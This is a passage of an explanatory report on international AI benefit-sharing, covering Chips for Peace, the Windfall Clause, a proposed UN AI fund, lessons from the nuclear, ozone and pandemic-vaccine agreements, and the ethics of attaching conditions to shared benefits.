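| Chips in its own data centre | Build and run its own systems | Repairs and future deliveries | Someone trains a dangerous model |
| Computing power on a provider's servers | Build and run systems within the provider's rules | All of it, at once | Sudden loss of service |
| Access to a finished model | Use the model | All of it, unless the weights are open | Misuse, or dependence on the provider |
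| Money | Buy whatever it needs most | Future payments | Waste or theft |

Computing power is easy to share. Governments could pool it, as European countries pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, and give researchers time on the machines. Participants at a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Skilled people are harder to share because they can leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, so a training programme may also need to create jobs for its graduates.

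Access is the quickest of the three to provide. In early 2025, moderate use of one leading model through its paid interface cost about $18 a month, or 9 per cent of average monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so a subsidy for access might soon cost much less. Money is the most flexible, because a country can spend it on nurses if it needs them more than chatbots. But money alone does not give a country influence over how companies build AI.

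Any of these agreements might be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly enough. If they don't, somebody has to pay to share the benefits, and governments have a poor record of keeping promises of aid. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it in 2023. Governments would also have to agree on what a fair share is. If a fund gave $10 million to every country, one with a million people would get $10 per person and one with 200 million would get 5 cents per person.

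Sharing can also increase risk by giving dangerous users better tools or drawing more countries into a race. Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance of winning an AI race with a prize worth $100 billion, and competing costs $10 billion. It expects to lose $5 billion by competing, so it stays out. If a leading country shares technology that raises the chance to 15 per cent, the country can expect to gain $5 billion and has reason to compete, perhaps by cutting back on safety tests. It would still stay out if it were promised $8 billion from the winner's profits for doing so. Sharing proceeds may therefore be safer than sharing technology, although governments that want their own AI industry may find it less attractive.

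Dennis and colleagues also expect governments to be least willing to share AI when it matters most strategically. They recommend starting with low-risk resources, such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for particular tasks in health or farming. Rivals do share some technology when accidents would hurt them both. For example, the United States gives other governments, including China's, satellite tracking data to prevent collisions.

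### Chips for Peace and the Oxford framework

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out the most direct version of the bargain. Its title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent global catastrophes, and to sharing the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also commit to stopping non-members from undermining either commitment. The sharing partly compensates for the burden of the rules, as *t* does in the example above.

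An intergovernmental organisation would publish safety standards, and each member would write them into its own laws. Models without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the agreement, so a ministry could set its own rules for a crop-disease app. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would review one another. The most powerful members would also use intelligence and diplomacy. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and software.

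That threat depends on who makes the chips. O'Keefe wrote that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. If non-members could buy Chinese chips that were nearly as good, exclusion might cost the country in the example $1 million a year instead of $4 million. It would then need a transfer of more than $2 million to join, instead of joining for nothing. Competition between suppliers would therefore weaken the coalition but improve the terms for poorer members. O'Keefe expects China to offer technological aid with fewer demands, so he wants the sharing to be generous and the recipients to be "in the driver's seat" when members design it. Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them, computing capacity to run them, training and cash.

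O'Keefe also notes that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. A provider could guard against this by sharing only what it hosts and can switch off, but recipients could then suddenly lose access, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. Sharing money or narrow tools avoids much of this conflict because the provider has less reason to want them back.

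The Oxford framework, from Adan and colleagues, begins with the people who might be left out. It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", and has three pillars:

- redistribution of economic gains;
- technology transfer and capacity-building;
- non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

Chips for Peace proposes sharing benefits to help persuade countries to accept the rules. The Oxford framework treats fair distribution as the aim and safety as a limit on how to achieve it. Both approaches can lead to the same treaty, but the Oxford framework includes countries whose cooperation nobody needs, while a coalition that shared benefits only to win members might exclude them.

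The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) lists mechanisms that experts discussed at a workshop in Oxford. One is a public infrastructure for AI, modelled on India's public payment system, that would offer open-weight models, data in many languages and credits for time on Indian supercomputers. For models safe enough to release openly, this would solve the recipient's problem of trust. Another is a patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together so that users do not have to negotiate with each one. Patent pools helped spread cheaper medicines, but an AI developer also needs computing power and data. A third is a review of what AI does in poorer countries after release, which could show whether a shared system was helping anyone.

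Ho and colleagues had earlier proposed a single organisation for much of this work. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would pool members' money, acquire or develop AI systems for groups that the market serves badly, and help those groups use them. It would need a large budget to develop frontier models itself, but a much smaller one to buy access to companies' models and adapt them.

### A share of the profits and a fund at the UN

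Companies could also promise to share their profits without a treaty. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed, an AI company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent of world output, about $1.2 trillion a year, and the company must give away 20 per cent of anything above it. A company with $100 billion in profits would owe nothing. One with $2 trillion would owe $160 billion, about $20 for each person on Earth. No company has come close to profits of that size.

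Such a promise is cheap to make early. If a company thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of ever owing $160 billion in a year, the expected cost is $1.6 billion. But if the payment came due, the company would save the full $160 billion by breaking its promise, so Dennis and colleagues suggest making the commitment legally binding from the start. They also note that directors have duties to shareholders and may struggle to justify such a large gift.

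OpenAI tried something similar by capping investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and promising any excess to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, though the non-profit kept about a quarter of the company. That stake could become very valuable, and it may pay out sooner than profits above a cap that the company might never have reached. But the change shows that a company can revise its promise before anyone outside has received anything.

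The Windfall Trust, a project backed by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, addresses who would distribute the money from a windfall. A trust could save time by preparing payment systems and rules in advance. But it can distribute only what companies or governments give it, so it does not replace a binding commitment to pay.

Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI would not have to wait for enormous profits. His 2025 report suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations text of the speech. The fund was still a proposal as of late November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

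The fund would concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity and help them write a national AI strategy, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. According to the report, the money should move a first group of countries up one level on a five-level scale within two to four years. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million a year over four years. This could pay for training and a small computing centre, but not a frontier model.

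Contributions would be voluntary. One idea is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions, so $1 trillion in transactions would raise $100 million to $500 million. The UN report compares this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, an organisation that funds medicines. But governments such as France's required airlines to collect that charge, while a platform could stop donating at any time. Governments have also announced larger sums for AI, including a $60 billion fund for Africa, though according to the report, several announcements did not identify where the money would come from.

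A country would not have to sign a safety treaty to receive money from the UN fund, and payments could depend instead on its progress in building capacity. At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked governments for a separate framework on AI risks, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can carry out the measures. Xinhua reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year. The support would make it easier for poor countries to join by reducing the $5 million compliance cost in the example. A country would still need the fund, or something like it, to put AI in its clinics.

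### The nuclear bargain

Chips for Peace is loosely based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty provides for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

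In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but so do the high cost of the weapons and American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan. Whatever the cause, fewer governments can start a nuclear war, which makes people safer even in countries that gave up nothing and received nothing under the treaty.

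Sharing the benefits, the other half of the bargain, has had much less money. The IAEA's fund for technical cooperation aims to collect roughly €90 million a year, or about €600,000 for each of the 150 or so countries the agency helps. Contributions to this fund are voluntary, while members must pay into the regular budget that covers most inspections.

The cooperation has still done some good. In the 1990s, the IAEA helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly disease among cattle. Technicians sterilised male flies with radiation and released so many that most wild females mated without producing young. By 1997 the fly was gone from the main island. Zanzibar's farmers owed this to the transfer of technology, and inspecting uranium elsewhere could not have removed the fly. The agency also gives such help to countries that have not accepted the treaty. Pakistan never signed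 it but gets technical cooperation because it belongs to the IAEA.

A later agreement with North Korea shows how a staged exchange can break down. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two new power reactors. The new reactors fell years behind schedule, and American officials concluded that North Korea was secretly working on another way to make bomb material. The oil shipments stopped in 2002, North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Each side could say that the other had broken its promise first. The agreement also offered benefits to a country that had caused alarm, while neighbours with better records got no similar offer.

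O'Keefe acknowledges that many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's sharing programmes fell short of their promises. Dennis and colleagues add that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made the world safer but also created a lasting inequality between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. An AI treaty could create a similar inequality if it permanently allowed only a few countries to build frontier systems and offered the rest little more than occasional training courses.

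### The ozone fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It gave poorer countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to meet its limits. Rich countries had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996, with small exceptions, and poorer ones by 2010.

The delay was not enough for China and India, which wanted cheap refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people. They joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory must spend $1 million on new equipment that will save it $300,000 in running costs, the fund pays up to $700,000. Rich countries contribute based on what they pay to the UN. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves projects. Members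 agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

The treaty also protects recipients if the money stops. It states that poorer countries' ability to comply depends on the promised finance and technology. A country that cannot meet its limits because it has not received this help can notify the other members, who must then consider what to do. Until they have done so, they cannot treat it as a rule-breaker. In the earlier example, the country would no longer have to keep spending $5 million after the provider had stopped paying. Members also face restrictions on trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so the treaty combines support for poorer members with a penalty for staying out.

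Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it first targeted. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The safety rule itself protects a herder in Niger from ultraviolet light even if she has never owned a refrigerator, but it didn't give her one. The treaty's fund made the rule work by bringing in countries that would otherwise have kept using CFCs, and their factories got modern equipment as a side effect.

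Because the fund pays for replacing chemicals, most of its money has gone where people made and used them. China has received far more than any other country. A fund that paid only the extra cost of AI safety rules would similarly help countries that have AI developers to regulate them, but a country with no developers would have few costs to claim. It would also be harder to run, because no one can say with much confidence what a slower AI industry would cost a country over ten years, whereas an engineer can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory.

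### Flu viruses and vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends on countries to send it samples of new flu viruses, which laboratories use to track outbreaks and companies use to make vaccines. In 2007, this safety system protected people elsewhere better than it protected Indonesians. Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu that year, after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could not expect to get.

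WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011. Countries share viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them sign contracts with WHO. Vaccine makers choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of their vaccine production in a flu pandemic and reserving at least another 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay a combined $28 million a year, which was originally half the network's running costs.

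The yearly payments have strengthened laboratories and flu monitoring in poorer countries. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the vaccines. The timing of deliveries would also matter a great deal. A company making 10 million doses a week could give WHO a million in the first week if it donated a tenth of its output as it was made. If it filled rich countries' orders first, it could donate the same total a year later, after many people had died.

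COVID-19 was not a flu, so the contracts did not apply. COVAX, an international programme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply. In the spring of 2021, India, home to COVAX's largest supplier, held back exports during a severe wave of infections. Any government might do the same, so a promise to share in an emergency is less reliable than doses already in storage. AI providers could face similar pressure if computing power ran short during a crisis.

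The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, would extend the bargain to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of that share free. Members left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens, which they were due to consider in May 2026. Poorer countries wanted binding contracts before companies could use their samples, while several rich countries worried that these would slow research. Countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect.

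Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, judge that benefit sharing in global health has generally not been fair, because poorer countries provide the genetic material but usually do not get the resulting products. Sharing viruses helps everyone, since laboratories can spot a new strain sooner, but a patient in Jakarta gets a vaccine only if a donor or government provides one or a contract requires it. AI test data could raise the same dispute. If Kenyan experts find that a model gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili, the developer can use their work to improve its product worldwide, and Kenya might reasonably ask for cheaper access in return.

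### When a benefit becomes a lever

If everyone is entitled to benefit from AI, it seems wrong to make people earn their share by obeying someone else's rules. Suppose I owe you $100 and refuse to pay unless you sign my petition. The petition may be for a good cause, and you may be better off signing than losing the money, but I am still using money I owe you to pressure you.

Governments do think of AI in these terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US foreign policy institute, recommends using chips as leverage to "cut smart deals" with countries that lean towards neither the US nor China. Dennis and colleagues describe a more troubling version, in which a powerful state restricts technology that would have spread through trade, then offers to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. The country that joined to avoid a $4 million loss was in this position. The World Internet Conference's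 *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese institutions, argues that export controls and technological blockades make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. This argument serves China's interests, but it may still be right about how governments react to threats.

Defenders of conditions can reply that the realistic alternative is often no sharing at all. Most rich countries miss the aid target, and the UN's AI fund has remained a proposal. The Cali Fund, agreed by governments in 2024, asks companies that profit from nature's genetic data to pay 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of turnover towards protecting nature. At the 0.1 per cent rate, one company with a turnover of $1 billion would be asked for $1 million. But payment is voluntary, and by October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why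 is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Conditions give a provider something in return, so it has more reason to keep paying.

This reply is only partly right. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, nearly $3 billion a year, without asking countries to accept a treaty on anything else. Its payments depend on results and on proper use of the money, but these conditions help the patients the money is meant for. Donors have funded generous programmes without a strategic bargain, at least when the need was urgent and they could count the people treated. AI's benefits are more varied and harder to count, so donors may be less willing to pay for them.

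A condition is easier to defend if it reduces a danger that the shared technology itself creates. A provider can reasonably require a country to guard powerful chips against theft, just as a car rental firm can require a driving licence. Requiring the country to vote with the provider at the UN, or to use only cloud services from the provider's companies, has no such justification. Enforcing even a fair condition can punish the wrong people. If a government breaks a rule on training dangerous models, cutting off its military laboratory makes sense, but cutting off the AI its hospitals use to read X-rays harms patients who had no say.

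Conditional sharing also leaves out poor countries with no AI industry. Providers offer benefits in exchange for compliance that matters to them, and the compliance of these countries matters very little. If these countries received only what they could bargain for, their people might get almost nothing, although their needs are among the greatest. Any agreement meant to benefit everyone would need to include some unconditional help, such as medical tools, connectivity and training. It could keep its conditions for large amounts of computing power and for models that could do serious harm.

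Poorer countries can set conditions too. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a government buying AI should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before they can enter markets. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could do without its business. India has a much larger market, and Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that it could use that size to demand better terms for other countries as well as itself. A group of such buyers could use a single contract to ask a developer for test results in their languages, lower prices for public hospitals and a year's notice before it withdraws a service.
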